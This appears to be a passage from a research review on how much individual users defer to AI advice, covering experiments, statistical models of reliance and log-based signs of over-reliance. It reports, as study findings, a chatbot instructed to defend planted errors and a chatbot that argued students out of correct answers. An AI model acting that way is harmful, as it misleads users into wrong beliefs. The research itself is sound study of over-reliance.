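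The same holds for checking a chatbot's answers. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult factual questions along with a chatbot's answers, three of them right and three wrong. Participants could look up anything, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted non-AI sources on all six questions and 63 on none. After the researchers accounted for differences between participants, the particular question had no measurable effect on whether someone checked.

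Neither experiment measured people's use of advice on a second day, so the consistency could come from a lasting trait or from a state that lasted an hour. *Who Listens to AI?* (Shu, Jia and He, 2026) suggests that a trait and a temporary state can affect advice-taking in the same way. In its first experiment, with 196 participants, people with more attachment anxiety, a tendency to fear rejection by those close to them, relied more on an AI's estimate of the weight of a person in a photograph, but not on a human's. The second experiment randomly assigned 248 other people to tasks designed to evoke secure, anxious or avoidant feelings, and found the same pattern. An assistant therefore could not tell from a user's close following of its advice whether she is generally anxious or only anxious that day.

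### Personality and accuracy

If some people consistently follow advice more than others, personality might help to identify them. Schultze and colleagues measured agency, the side of personality that concerns independence and belief in one's own competence, by asking students how well adjectives such as "self-reliant" described them. Across three studies with 793 students in total, more agentic students gave advice less weight (a correlation of −0.11). The link appeared in the first two studies but was close to zero (−0.02) in the third and largest. Communion, which covers warmth and concern for others, had no reliable relationship with advice-taking.

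A correlation of −0.11 barely helps predict what one person will do. The average weight of advice in these studies was about 0.22, and for a user one standard deviation above average in agency, an assistant should lower its guess only to about 0.21.

Agentic students also made slightly smaller errors in their initial estimates, with a correlation of −0.09 between agency and error. They took less advice partly because they thought themselves more competent, and on average they were right, so the lower weight they gave to advice was partly justified.

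It was only partly justified, because nearly everyone in these studies under-used advice. A weight of 0.22 is optimal only if the adviser's typical error is almost twice the student's own. The adviser was a previous participant of median accuracy, so few students could have been that much more accurate than him.

This complicates comparisons between users, because a difference in the weight two users give an assistant's advice is a difference in over-deference only if their optimal weights are the same. Suppose an assistant's typical error on a job is 10 hours. One user's typical error is also 10 hours, and she gives the assistant's estimates a weight of 0.4. Another user's is 15 hours, and he gives them a weight of 0.6. Their optimal weights are 0.50 and 0.69, so both under-use the advice by about the same amount, even though he follows it much more than she does.

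Narcissism has nearly the same correlation with advice-taking as agency. *Don't tell me what to do! Narcissism and advice taking* (Stöcker and Schütz, 2024) combined 11 studies of 2,697 people and found a correlation of −0.12, which did not depend on whether the researchers had presented the adviser as an expert. According to Schultze and colleagues, earlier work by Kausel and colleagues found that narcissism was largely unrelated to accuracy before advice. If so, narcissistic people, unlike agentic people, don't seem to have greater initial accuracy as a reason to ignore advice.

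### Age and nationality

The meta-analysis that found no effect of age on advice-taking included hardly any older people. *The weight of advice in older age* (Bailey, Ebner and colleagues, 2021) compared 57 adults aged 18 to 37 with 56 aged 62 to 84. The older group was more likely than the younger group to adjust its estimates after advice from an expert, and especially after advice from a novice. Older adults with poorer working memory rated the novice's advice more highly, while those with better fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about new problems) rated the expert's more highly. This suggests that some older people find it harder to tell good advisers from bad ones, and that their age matters less than their memory and reasoning.

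In comparisons between countries, a difference in knowledge can easily look like a difference in deference. Mercier and colleagues found that Japanese students were more likely than French students to adopt advice outright. But Schultze and Chen (2025), in *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, point out that the questions included the year of Marilyn Monroe's death and the completion date of the Empire State Building. The Japanese students' first answers were much less accurate, so they had more reason to take advice.

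Schultze and Chen designed a task that requires no such knowledge. Participants estimate a region's annual rainfall from several imperfect measurements, then see the estimate of a simulated colleague who has separate measurements of the same quality. The optimal weight on the colleague's estimate depends only on how many measurements each has. When Schultze and Chen compared Chinese and German students, the students and the colleague had equally good information on average, so the optimal average weight was 0.50. The 142 Chinese students gave the colleague's estimate an average weight of 0.44, which was closer to the optimum than the 149 German students' average of 0.37.

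The two groups also overlapped heavily. Given the spread within each country, a randomly chosen Chinese student would give advice more weight than a randomly chosen German student about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

The Chinese students used advice better only on average. The German students responded more to who had the better information. When the student had six measurements and the adviser three, the optimal weight on the advice was 0.33. The effects that Schultze and Chen report imply average weights of about 0.43 for the Chinese students and 0.31 for the Germans, so the Chinese students over-deferred in that situation even though they under-used advice overall.

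### Who accepts wrong answers from a chatbot

Attitudes to AI predict how people take its advice somewhat better than personality or nationality does. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch asked 200 US adults to plan four events, such as a camping trip, with the option of seeing an AI's plan. Before each event, participants rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. Those who were more confident in the AI asked for its plan more often and copied it more closely, while those who were more confident in themselves did both less.

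Self-confidence was weakly linked to copying. A difference of one standard deviation in self-confidence went with a difference of only 0.03 in similarity to the AI's text, on a scale from 0 to 1. Still, participants' confidence about the specific event predicted how closely they copied. Age, education, occupation and the general opinions of AI they gave at the end did not predict it.

Self-confidence was also a poor sign that someone used the advice well. Colombatto and colleagues had secretly removed an important step from each AI plan. The step appeared in 15% of the plans people wrote after seeing the AI's plan, compared with 30% of those written without seeing it. Self-confident people were no better at supplying the missing step. Among those who asked for the AI's plan, the more self-confident wrote slightly less complete plans. Unlike the agentic students, self-confident people seem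 to have had no extra skill to justify relying on themselves.

In Yazan and colleagues' experiment with factual questions, participants whose general trust in chatbots was one standard deviation higher had twice the odds of accepting a wrong answer and about 70% higher odds of accepting a right one. Across all six questions, trusting participants were neither more nor less accurate than sceptical ones. In signal detection terms, people differed in response bias (how readily they accepted answers), but six questions were too few to reveal any differences in discrimination (how well they told right answers from wrong ones).

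The researchers designed the chatbot to be wrong on half of the questions. If it had been right nine times out of ten, trusting users would probably have been more accurate than sceptical ones.

Other influences were at least as strong as trust. A warm, emoji-filled style, assigned at random, also doubled the odds of accepting a wrong answer. Participants were much less likely to accept an answer if they thought the question was hard for the chatbot. An increase of one standard deviation in rated difficulty cut the odds to about a sixth when the answer was wrong and a fifth when it was right. However, participants rated difficulty after answering, so some may have called a question hard because they had already found a mistake.

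Participants who said they were familiar with a question's topic were more likely to accept a wrong answer. Professional experience may be a better guide to who will resist wrong advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which compares tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring, reports that when both groups saw only the AI's suggested labels and these were wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 75.5%. The tutors' advantage is modest, and both error rates include mistakes people would have made without the AI. Experience can also lead people to use advice too little, as professional forecasters did in Logg and colleagues' experiments.

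Jones and colleagues found that people with a high need for cognition (those who enjoy thinking hard) were best at resisting a chatbot's persuasion. Resistance helps only when the advice is wrong, so this result could just mean that these people are harder to persuade of anything.

### Starting from a guess about the user

An assistant has to assume something about a user before it has seen her respond to any advice. It could base this assumption on her age, nationality or personality and revise it as it observes her choices. The argument for doing this is that even weak information improves predictions on average, and the first few choices are so noisy that the starting assumption matters.

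The traits above don't add much, however, compared with what the user knows about the question. Schultze and Chen first tried the rainfall task on 83 German students, varying the number of measurements from none to five for both student and adviser. The average weights were:

| Who had measurements | Average weight of advice | Optimal weight |
|---|---|---|
| Only the adviser | 0.89 | 1 |
| Both, or neither, in equal number | 0.44 | 0.50 |
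| Only the student | 0.08 | 0 |

The weight given to advice changed by 0.81 depending on who had information, compared with 0.07 between countries and about 0.01 per standard deviation of agency. The students knew exactly how many measurements each side had, which real users rarely do, so the effect of knowledge is probably smaller outside the laboratory, but it would have to be many times smaller to match the effect of a personality trait.

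Even an accurate prediction of the weight a user gives to advice would not show whether she defers too much, because the weight of 0.89 in the table is under-use and the weight of 0.08 is over-deference. Users can be expected to follow the assistant's advice more on questions they find hard, and they are usually right to.

Starting from group membership can also be unfair. Suppose 30% of users over 65 defer too much, and 20% of younger users do. An assistant that warned all the older users and only them would warn seven people who don't need it for every three who do, and would leave a fifth of younger users without help. Some older users might then start to ignore good advice, and those who used advice well would still be warned because of their age. Starting from personality raises a privacy problem too, because the assistant would have to give users a questionnaire or infer their traits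 from what they write.

The best reply is that equal treatment can also be unfair. If some older people struggle to tell good advice from bad, an assistant that ignores this gives them too little protection. But Bailey, Ebner and colleagues link the difficulty to memory and reasoning, which vary widely among people of the same age. The assistant could respond to signs of the difficulty itself in users of any age, such as when a user accepts a figure that contradicts one she gave earlier.

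## Models that estimate a user's reliance as choices arrive

An assistant can start with a guess about how much weight a user puts on its advice, then revise that guess each time she responds to advice. It can also estimate how far off its current guess may be. Since the early 2020s, researchers have built more elaborate models of how people respond to AI advice, mostly to predict whether a person will follow it. Judging whether the person should follow it requires different information.

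### A running estimate

Suppose users' true weights on the assistant's advice are normally distributed with a mean of 0.39, as Bailey and colleagues found for human advisers, and a standard deviation of 0.20. Suppose also that a single measured weight is normally distributed around the user's true weight with a standard deviation of 0.35. Both standard deviations are illustrative.

Before the user has responded to anything, the assistant's best guess is 0.39, give or take 0.20. After each response, it moves its estimate part of the way towards the new measurement:

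new estimate = old estimate + K × (measured weight − old estimate)

K = P / (P + R)

Here P is the variance of the assistant's current estimate for this user, and R is the variance of a single measurement. At the start, P is 0.20², or 0.04, and R is 0.35², or 0.1225, so K is 0.25. If the first measured weight is 0.80, the estimate rises from 0.39 to 0.49. P then shrinks to (1 − K)P, so K falls to 0.20 for the second answer and keeps falling. Engineers call this rule a Kalman filter and use it to track moving objects from noisy readings.

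Suppose the user's first five answers give the assistant's advice an average weight of 0.80, and the optimal weight is 0.69, as it was when her typical error was 15 hours and the assistant's was 10. The running estimate of her weight is only 0.64, give or take 0.12, so the chance that she defers too much, meaning that her true weight exceeds the optimum, is about 35%, even though her average is above it. The table shows how this changes if her answers keep averaging 0.80.

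| Number of answers | Estimated weight | Give or take | Chance that her weight exceeds 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 13% |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 35% |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 78% |
| 50 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 96% |

With 20 answers, the assistant can infer that she probably gives its advice too much weight, but not that this harms her, because missing the optimal weight by 0.06 adds almost no error.

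The result after five answers also depends heavily on the assumed noise, and even more on the assumed starting average. Schreiner and colleagues' experiment on invented psychology findings implied noise of about 0.52 in a single measured weight, which would lower the chance that this user exceeds the optimum from 35% to 20%. Liu and Sinchaisri's average weights for AI advice were close to the assumed 0.39, but their pooled weight for the enterprise AI was 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.42 to 0.79. An assistant that started from 0.65 would put the chance at 67%, so it could reach the opposite conclusion from the same five answers.

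### When the user changes

So far the calculation assumes that the user's true weight stays the same. But people's advice-taking scores differ from one fortnight to the next and can change within a session. After only four conversations with feedback, Jones and colleagues' students followed a reliable assistant to a wrong answer about three times as often as they followed an unreliable one. Users may rarely get such quick feedback outside the laboratory. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial, dietary or career advice often arrive late, although a user might still notice the assistant contradicting itself or a fact she knows well.

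To allow for change, the assistant can add a little uncertainty to P between one answer and the next. If the user's weight shifts each time by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05, K stops shrinking at about 0.13, and old answers lose half their influence after about five new ones. The estimate's margin of error never falls below 0.13, roughly its value after five answers from a user who doesn't change. If every answer comes out at 0.80, the chance that her weight exceeds 0.69 is 77% after 20 answers, almost the same as before, but it levels off at about 81% as she gives more.

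An assistant that ignores changes in a user's reliance can become confident in a wrong estimate. Suppose a user gives 15 answers that put a weight of 0.80 on the assistant's advice, notices a serious mistake by the assistant, and then gives five answers at 0.30, her new true weight. An assistant that assumes a constant weight will estimate 0.64, give or take 0.07, and treat 0.30 as almost impossible. One that allows for drift will estimate 0.53, give or take 0.13. This is still too high but closer, and the wider margin better reflects how uncertain the assistant should be.

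Real users' trust in an AI may change in jumps rather than small steps. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each made 30 decisions with AI help, ten each on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. After each decision, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, their estimate didn't change.

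Biswas and colleagues compared these reports with a simple Bayesian rule. Under this rule, someone who expects the AI to be right 70% of the time, with confidence equivalent to having seen ten cases, should lower that estimate to 7/11, or 64%, after one failure. Across all reports, people moved about half as far as the rule implied. Among only the reports that changed, they moved about 95% as far, but selecting those cases inflates the figure, and an unchanged report may hide a small change in belief or reflect a habit of rounding. Still, reports changed more often when the outcome was further from what the person expected. An assistant might therefore do better to become less certain of its estimate of a user's reliance after a conspicuous error than to assume the same amount of change after every answer. However, these were reports of belief, and people's reliance might change differently.

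The experiment also shows how hard it is to learn an individual's pattern of change. Biswas and colleagues fitted 18 models of belief change to each person's ten reports on a task. They then simulated people who followed a known model and checked whether the fitting procedure identified it. It did so for 60% of simulated people who never changed their report, 48% of those who changed only after enough evidence and 40% of those who reacted differently to successes and failures. For the other four models they give results for, the rate was 4% to 16%. Ten reports may therefore be enough to detect that a user's reports are flat, but are rarely enough to identify how she learns.

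### Whether a user moves, and how far

A single running weight also does not distinguish between declining, compromising and adopting. An average weight of 0.80 over five answers could come from five large compromises, or from four adoptions and one refusal. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, separate the decision whether to use the advice at all (activation) from the decision how far to move after choosing to use it (integration).

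Over 1,100 crowdworkers took part in a series of judge-advisor experiments with two-option questions. They judged which period a painting came from, which American city a photograph showed, whether an online comment was sarcastic, or whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. For each of 32 questions, participants answered by moving a slider between the two options, saw advice marked on the same scale, and answered again. The advice was the average answer of about 50 earlier participants, sometimes shifted at random, but it was labelled as coming from either an AI or a person. Participants received no feedback on individual questions.

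The label mainly affected activation, meaning whether participants noticeably changed their answer. On paintings, they did so in 52.3% of cases when the advice was labelled as AI and 46.0% when it was labelled as human. On sarcasm, where most participants thought people would do better than an AI, the figures were 34.0% and 39.8%. When participants did change their answer, the label had no detectable effect on the size of the change.

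The model has a regression for each stage. In the activation stage, participants had 44% lower odds of using the advice for each standard deviation of added confidence in their first answer, and 28% higher odds for each standard deviation of stronger belief in the source's ability. The model also gives each participant a personal tendency to use advice that stays constant across the 32 questions, so it cannot represent a user who becomes more or less trusting over time.

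Vodrahalli and colleagues tested their explanation by refitting the model to data from people in Britain and Asia and from 37 dermatologists deciding whether to biopsy a skin lesion. Confidence in the first answer mattered in every group, which suggests that the explanation applies across settings. But regression coefficients don't show how often the model would correctly predict what a new user does next.

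They also don't show who used advice well. More experienced dermatologists were less likely to use the AI's advice. The AI was right on 83.3% of the lesions and the dermatologists on about 68% before advice, so many of them could have gained by using the advice more. But the most experienced may have been accurate enough to have good reason to ignore it.

### Estimating an answer the user never gave

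Vodrahalli and colleagues' procedure requires the user's own answer from before she sees the advice, which an assistant seldom has in ordinary use. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, estimated reliance without that answer. They asked 60 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "bicycle". Participants saw the AI's suggestion from the start on three quarters of the 256 photographs and worked alone on the rest.

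The unaided answers show how able each participant is and how hard each photograph is. From these, Tejeda and colleagues estimate θ, the chance that the participant would have classified a photograph correctly without help:

log(θ / (1 − θ)) = s × a − d

where a is the person's ability, d is the photograph's difficulty and s describes how sharply the photograph separates able people from less able ones. If α is the chance that the person switches to the AI's answer when it differs from her own, then on photographs that the AI classifies correctly

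Pr(final answer right) = θ + (1 − θ)α

Suppose someone would get 60% of such photographs right alone and gets 84% right when shown a correct suggestion. Then 0.84 = 0.60 + 0.40α, so α is 0.6. We can therefore estimate, without observing any switches, that she switches to the AI's answer in about 60% of disagreements.

In the full model, α depends on the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and which of three AI systems the person used. One system was less accurate than people, one was about as accurate and one was more accurate. People relied on the AI most when they were unsure and it was confident, and they relied more on the more accurate systems. A separate group of 75 people, who did give their own answers first, showed similar patterns. Tejeda and colleagues also tested the model by holding back a tenth of each person's data at a time and predicting it from the rest. The predictions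 followed the main trends in accuracy but somewhat underestimated the benefit of AI help.

The method requires the correct answers and many people's unaided answers to the same questions. A user's question about her own project has no such record. Shared mistakes can also look like reliance, because Tejeda and colleagues assume that a person who errs is equally likely to pick any of the 15 wrong categories. Suppose blurred photographs of wolf-like dogs lead both people and the AI to answer "bear". Under this assumption, a user who is right 60% of the time would pick the AI's wrong answer by coincidence only 2.7% of the time. If she actually picks it 20% of the time while ignoring the AI completely, those photographs alone would suggest that she switches to the AI's answer in 18% of disagreements.

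#### Modelling unaided judgment first

Li, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, also begin with what people would decide alone, but they infer it from the features of the case. They showed people patient profiles, with details such as age, body mass index and blood glucose, and asked whether each patient had diabetes. Of the 202 participants, 53 worked alone, 50 saw an AI's recommendation immediately, 53 saw it only after giving their own answer, and 46 saw which two features had most influenced the AI but not its recommendation. The AI was right 87% of the time.

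Li and colleagues first used the people who worked alone to estimate how much weight an average person gives to each feature. They then represented the AI's influence as a change in those weights. For someone who sees the recommendation at once, the tendency to answer "diabetes" is

sigmoid((w + s × c × δ) · x)

where x is the list of the patient's features and w the weights the person would give them alone. The sign s is +1 if the AI recommends "diabetes" and −1 if it doesn't, c is the AI's confidence, and δ is the person's own susceptibility to the AI. The sigmoid function turns the total into a number between 0 and 1, and the predicted answer is "diabetes" if that number, averaged over plausible values of w, exceeds one half.

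The model of unaided judgment predicted 67.3% of decisions correctly. To predict decisions made with AI help, Li and colleagues fitted δ to a random half of each person's 30 decisions and tested the model on the other half.

| Form of AI help | Li and colleagues' model | Best standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation shown at once | 80.0% | 76.8% |
| Recommendation shown after the user's own answer | 82.5% | 81.2% |
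| Important features only | 71.5% | 72.8% |

The model reached these figures only after seeing half of each user's decisions. It beat the best standard method by about three percentage points when people saw the recommendation immediately and by about one point when they answered before seeing it, but it did slightly worse when they saw only the important features. Prediction accuracy also needs to be compared with that of the simplest rule. In Jones and colleagues' conversations, always predicting that the user would agree with the AI would have been right 83% of the time.

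The 67.3% may matter more for an assistant, because if it uses such a model to infer what a user would have said alone, it will be wrong about a third of the time. Each error can make an independent decision look like a switch or hide a real switch. The model also leaves out any change over the 30 decisions.

### Tracking trust during a session

The same three researchers had already modelled change over time. *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2023) uses a hidden Markov model, which represents a person as moving between states that nobody can observe directly. The three states are labelled low, medium and high trust. The model has a chance of starting in each state, a chance of accepting the AI's recommendation in each state, and chances of moving between states after each outcome.

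Suppose a user accepts 30% of recommendations when her trust in the AI is low, 60% when it is medium and 90% when it is high, and the three levels are equally likely at first. If she accepts a recommendation, their probabilities become 17%, 33% and 50%. If she accepts another and her trust hasn't changed, they become 7%, 29% and 64%, and the chance that she accepts the next one is 77%. If the AI then turns out to have been wrong, the model shifts some probability towards lower trust.

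Li and colleagues collected data from 245 people who each made 20 predictions about whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI was right on 15 of the 20, and participants learned after each decision whether they had been right. The researchers trained their model on four fifths of the participants and predicted the choices of the rest. It scored higher on Macro-F1 than all their comparison models, which included standard machine learning methods and a model of people weighing costs and benefits. Macro-F1 gives equal importance to predicting acceptances and rejections, so a model can't score well by always predicting the more common one. A chart in the paper shows the size of the advantage.

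This model comes closer than the others to what an assistant would need, because it can revise its estimate after every choice. But Li and colleagues warn that it may not work without prompt feedback about whether the AI was right. It also treats any final decision that matches the AI's recommendation as acceptance, so a user who would have given the same answer alone counts as relying on the AI.

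Li and colleagues labelled a state "high trust" because people in it accept more recommendations, but some of the transitions the model learned between states don't look much like trust. People in the low-trust state were 19 percentage points more likely to stay there after accepting right advice than after accepting wrong advice. In the high-trust state, people were 15 points more likely to stay after right advice, as expected.

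#### More recent attempts

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tried to estimate trust itself during a session. Participants answered 30 questions in a row, on school science or, if they were doctors, on medical diagnosis. For each question, they gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's prediction and confidence, answered again, learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

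Users deferred to the AI more often when they reported more trust in it. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. Srinivasan and Thomason grouped disagreements by the user's last trust rating and found that the share in which users switched to the AI's answer correlated with trust at 0.80 to 0.95. These correlations describe averages over many choices, so single choices would be much harder to predict.

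The researchers then asked whether an assistant could do without the ratings. They tried four simple rules and a trained regression, using 45 sessions to set them up and 30 others to test them. One rule uses the AI's accuracy over the last five questions. Another keeps a running score:

new score = r × outcome + (1 − r) × old score

where the outcome is +1 if the AI was right and −1 if it was wrong. This has the same form as the running estimate for a user who drifts, with r in the place of K.

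On the test sessions, the correlations between estimated and reported trust ranged from 0.25 to 0.51, so the estimates accounted for at most about a quarter of the variation in trust. Srinivasan and Thomason also tested how well each method detected moments of very high or low trust. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged moments that are correct with the share of real ones that the method finds. No method scored above 0.5, which is the score a method would get if, for example, half of its flags were false and it missed half of the real moments.

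The four simple rules may do badly partly because they estimate trust from the AI's record, not from whether the user took its advice. Two users who have seen the same successes and failures can trust the AI to very different degrees. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest using richer information and having language models estimate trust from the conversation.

Srinivasan and Thomason criticise a method by Bhatt and colleagues that learns during use which form of AI support suits a particular person. The method assumes that the person's response to each form stays the same, but they argue that every interaction changes the person's trust and therefore their later reliance. Swaroop and colleagues instead used probe questions to estimate how likely a user was to over-rely later.

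*From Text to Trust* (2025) applies a hidden-state model to text written by a language model. The hidden-state model updates after each piece of analysis the user reads and predicts her final decision, so it follows changes of mind within a single decision. To cope with limited data about each person, *Mix and Match* describes the population as a mixture of types and infers how each type relies on AI. Sorting a user into one of a few types should require observing fewer choices than estimating everything about her separately, but it will misdescribe anyone who fits none of the types.

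Most of these models still come from experiments in which people answer a series of similar questions and the AI gives one recommendation for each. Ibrahim and colleagues call for measures that follow reliance turn by turn in conversation, including whether an assistant's early suggestions anchor later decisions. Such measures would draw on chat text and other usage records, which contain signals these models leave out.

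### Predicting deference and judging it

The published models mostly predict whether a user will accept a recommendation. Even a perfect prediction that she will accept every one does not by itself show whether she should, because that depends on how accurate she and the assistant are.

| Model | What it estimates | Updates after each choice? | Judges whether the user should follow the advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
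| Vodrahalli and colleagues | Whether the user moves, and how far | No | No |
| Tejeda and colleagues | How often the user switches to the AI's answer | No | Yes, after the experiment |
| Li and colleagues, hidden states | Whether the user's decision will match the AI's | Yes, with feedback | No |
| Li and colleagues, unaided judgment first | The user's final decision | No | No |
| Srinivasan and Thomason | The user's reported trust | Yes, with feedback | No |

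In the income experiment, Li and colleagues called accepting a wrong recommendation "inappropriate acceptance". Such terms can be misleading, because a user can accept wrong recommendations without deferring too much. The AI was wrong on five of the 20 profiles, so anyone who accepted every recommendation made five inappropriate acceptances. Yet accepting every recommendation would have been the best policy for someone who is right less than 75% of the time alone and can't spot the AI's errors. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge a similar limit in their own work, where the AI responded to high trust whether or not it was excessive. They note that high trust may be less of a problem when the AI is much more accurate than the user.

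To judge people's reliance, Tejeda and colleagues used the correct answers to work out when a person with a given level of confidence should have switched to the AI's answer. The best policy was always to switch at some combinations of the user's and the AI's confidence and never to switch at others. The average participant's policy did better than 97% of randomly drawn policies for the least accurate AI, 87% for the middle one and 92% for the most accurate. Participants seem to have relied on the AI sensibly, though random policies are a weak baseline. They were also classifying photographs of everyday objects and got feedback after each one, so they had a good chance to learn when to trust themselves.

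To make this judgment for a new question, an assistant would need to know how often each combination of available signals occurs with each right answer. Guo and colleagues' rational decision-maker has this joint distribution. The user's chance of being right on a particular case is the hardest part to get.

*Who Should I Trust* (2023) describes a way to estimate how likely a person is to be right about the current case. The method fits a decision tree, a set of if-then rules, to the person's past decisions. Because there are few decisions to learn from, the person then corrects the rules to match how she really decides. The method compares the rules with past cases whose answers are known, giving more weight to cases similar to the current one. It suits repeated decisions with recorded outcomes, such as loan approvals, but would be hard to apply to the varied questions that people ask a chatbot.

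Uncertainty about the user's accuracy can matter more than uncertainty about her behaviour. In the running example, after 20 answers in which the user's weight on the advice averages 0.80, the chance that she gives it too much weight is 78% if the optimal weight is known to be 0.69. If the optimal weight is instead 0.69 give or take 0.15, the chance is 63%. Even if the assistant then learned that her true weight was exactly 0.80, the chance would be only 77%.

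A short record of behaviour can also be informative if the assistant has good information about its own accuracy and the user's. If it knew that the user's typical error was 10 hours and its own was 15, the optimal weight on its advice would be 0.31. Given the same five answers, the probability of over-deference would then rise from 35% to above 99%.

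## What interaction logs and conversations reveal

Most of the methods described so far require the user's own answer, or many other people's answers to the same question. An ordinary chat seldom contains either, but users leave other traces when they copy text, rewrite it, object to it, ask follow-up questions or end the chat without replying. Researchers have looked for over-deference in interaction logs, which list clicks, scrolling and keystrokes, and in transcripts, which contain only what the user and the assistant wrote.

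### Clicks, scrolling and copied text

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* is the most direct attempt to connect such traces with over-reliance. In it, 77 people recruited at two universities did three kinds of task with a chatbot built on GPT-4. The researchers had planted believable errors in the chatbot's answers and told it to defend them if challenged.

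| Task | Planted errors | Over-reliance score |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 15 items by their importance for surviving on the moon or in the desert | A wrong ranking, with plausible reasons | How much worse the participant's ranking was with the chatbot than without it |
| Summarise a 700-word science article | 11 altered facts | Share of the 11 that ended up in the summary |
| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices | Share of the 20 that ended up in the plan |

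All three scores measure acceptance of wrong advice, so they measure reliance by its outcome. Only the ranking task compares each participant's aided work with their unaided work. The other two scores also depend on how much a participant writes, since a summary that mentions four facts can't contain more than four of the errors.

A browser extension recorded what participants did on the task page and the chat page. The researchers cut these logs into overlapping windows of six lengths, from 10 to 60 seconds, and used a neural network and a clustering algorithm to group windows with similar sequences of actions. This produced 154 clusters, of which the researchers kept the 54 whose over-reliance scores were similar in two separate parts of the data. In 18 of these, the scores were clearly high or low. The researchers then read the most typical sequences and compared them with participants'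 accounts of how they had worked.

Copying shows the contrast most clearly. While planning the trip, high scorers copied and pasted five or six times within a minute, often whole paragraphs, and left the text as it was. Low scorers did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted. The other four patterns were:

- Low scorers on the summary and the trip often scrolled through the task page near the start, apparently reading it before they turned to the chatbot.
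- In the ranking task, some high scorers switched between the chatbot and the task three or four times in ten seconds, looking up one item after another. Low scorers read the chatbot's answer and then ranked a series of items without going back.
- When summarising, high scorers scrolled quickly to an obvious place on the page and copied or pasted a long passage. Low scorers placed the cursor precisely and changed individual words.
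- Some high scorers in the ranking task sat idle for a while, then typed and deleted text in the chat before sending a question.

Copying and over-reliance are linked partly because the chatbot's text contained the errors, so anyone who pasted it unchanged carried them into the plan. With an accurate chatbot, the same people would have finished quickly and had good plans.

### Users who doubted the assistant and then agreed

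The last pattern covers only nine participants, but it matters for an assistant because it looks like careful thought. These people paused and then questioned the chatbot about its ranking. One pointed out that there is no air on the moon, which is a good reason to doubt the chatbot's claim that matches are crucial there. Yet their over-reliance scores were high. One participant reported discussing a disagreement with the chatbot "and it convinced me". The researchers suggest that these users sensed a possible mistake but didn't check it against another source.

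These users' doubts didn't protect them because they took those doubts back to the assistant that had made the error. Suppose a user thinks there is a 60% chance that the assistant is right. If it can defend its answer convincingly 95% of the time when it is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong, a convincing defence should raise her estimate only to 61%. Confirmation from a reference work that confirms 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones should raise it to 93%. Users who treat a fluent defence as independent confirmation will raise their estimates far too much. Jones and colleagues' students, whom a chatbot often argued out of correct answers they had felt sure of, may have made the same mistake.

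An assistant that counted follow-up questions as a sign of independence would therefore misjudge these users. But a user's objection can partly replace the missing initial estimate. If she hears 60 hours and replies that this seems a lot, the assistant can infer that her own figure was lower, but not by how much. If she accepts 60 after an explanation, the conversation shows that she changed her mind. To judge whether she should have, the assistant would need to determine whether the explanation contained anything she could verify.

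The danger is probably smaller than the experiment suggests, because this chatbot never admitted a mistake. Asking again is a better check when an assistant sometimes corrects itself.

### Other causes of the same behaviour

The researchers gave each participant one score per task and attached it to every window from that task. A 15-minute session contains nearly 900 overlapping ten-second windows. If a user checks every museum price and then pastes in a list of restaurants unread, the windows for both activities get the same score. The clusters can therefore show what people with high scores tend to do, but not when someone accepted an error. Despite the large number of windows, the pattern of rapid switching among high scorers comes from only seven participants.

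Time pressure could produce much the same behaviour. The researchers set a 15-minute limit, made the tasks hard enough that participants would need the chatbot, and told them to use it. Someone short of time will paste long passages whatever she thinks of the chatbot, and so will someone who doesn't care about the result. The researchers acknowledge both explanations, and add that some users may not know that chatbots invent facts.

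Only one of the five patterns, reading the task first, appeared in more than one kind of task, so a threshold such as five pastes a minute may not apply outside trip planning. The researchers say they have too little data to build a predictive model, so we don't know how often an assistant using these patterns would be right about a new user.

### Asking for help before trying

*TutorTrace* (Barron, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions on new people. The researchers recorded 480 students in introductory programming classes working on a short exercise with an AI tutor available beside the code. The tutor gave questions and hints rather than solutions. Barron and colleagues divided students' requests into guided ones, which name a specific problem or goal, and dependent ones, which leave the tutor to work out what is wrong or what to do next. Pasting in code without a question counted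 as dependent.

GPT-4o labelled the requests. Two human raters who classified 97 of them agreed closely with each other (κ = 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They agreed less closely with GPT-4o (κ = 0.71 and 0.69), so the labels being predicted are somewhat unreliable.

Barron and colleagues then tried to predict the type of request from the student's activity in the 15 seconds before sending it, without using the text. They trained their model on one class and tested it on another with the same teacher and exercise. The best version had an AUROC of 0.717, which means it would score a dependent request higher than a guided one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the scores for both types follow normal curves with the same spread, a cutoff that caught half of the dependent requests would also flag about a fifth of the guided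 ones.

Whether the student had edited or run any code before asking was a simpler signal, and it worked better for the first request. Of 30 students who had done neither, 29 sent a dependent request, compared with about 30% of those who had tried something first. The signal was much weaker for later requests. When students had done no work since the tutor's last reply, 74% of their requests were dependent, compared with 64% to 68% when they had done some.

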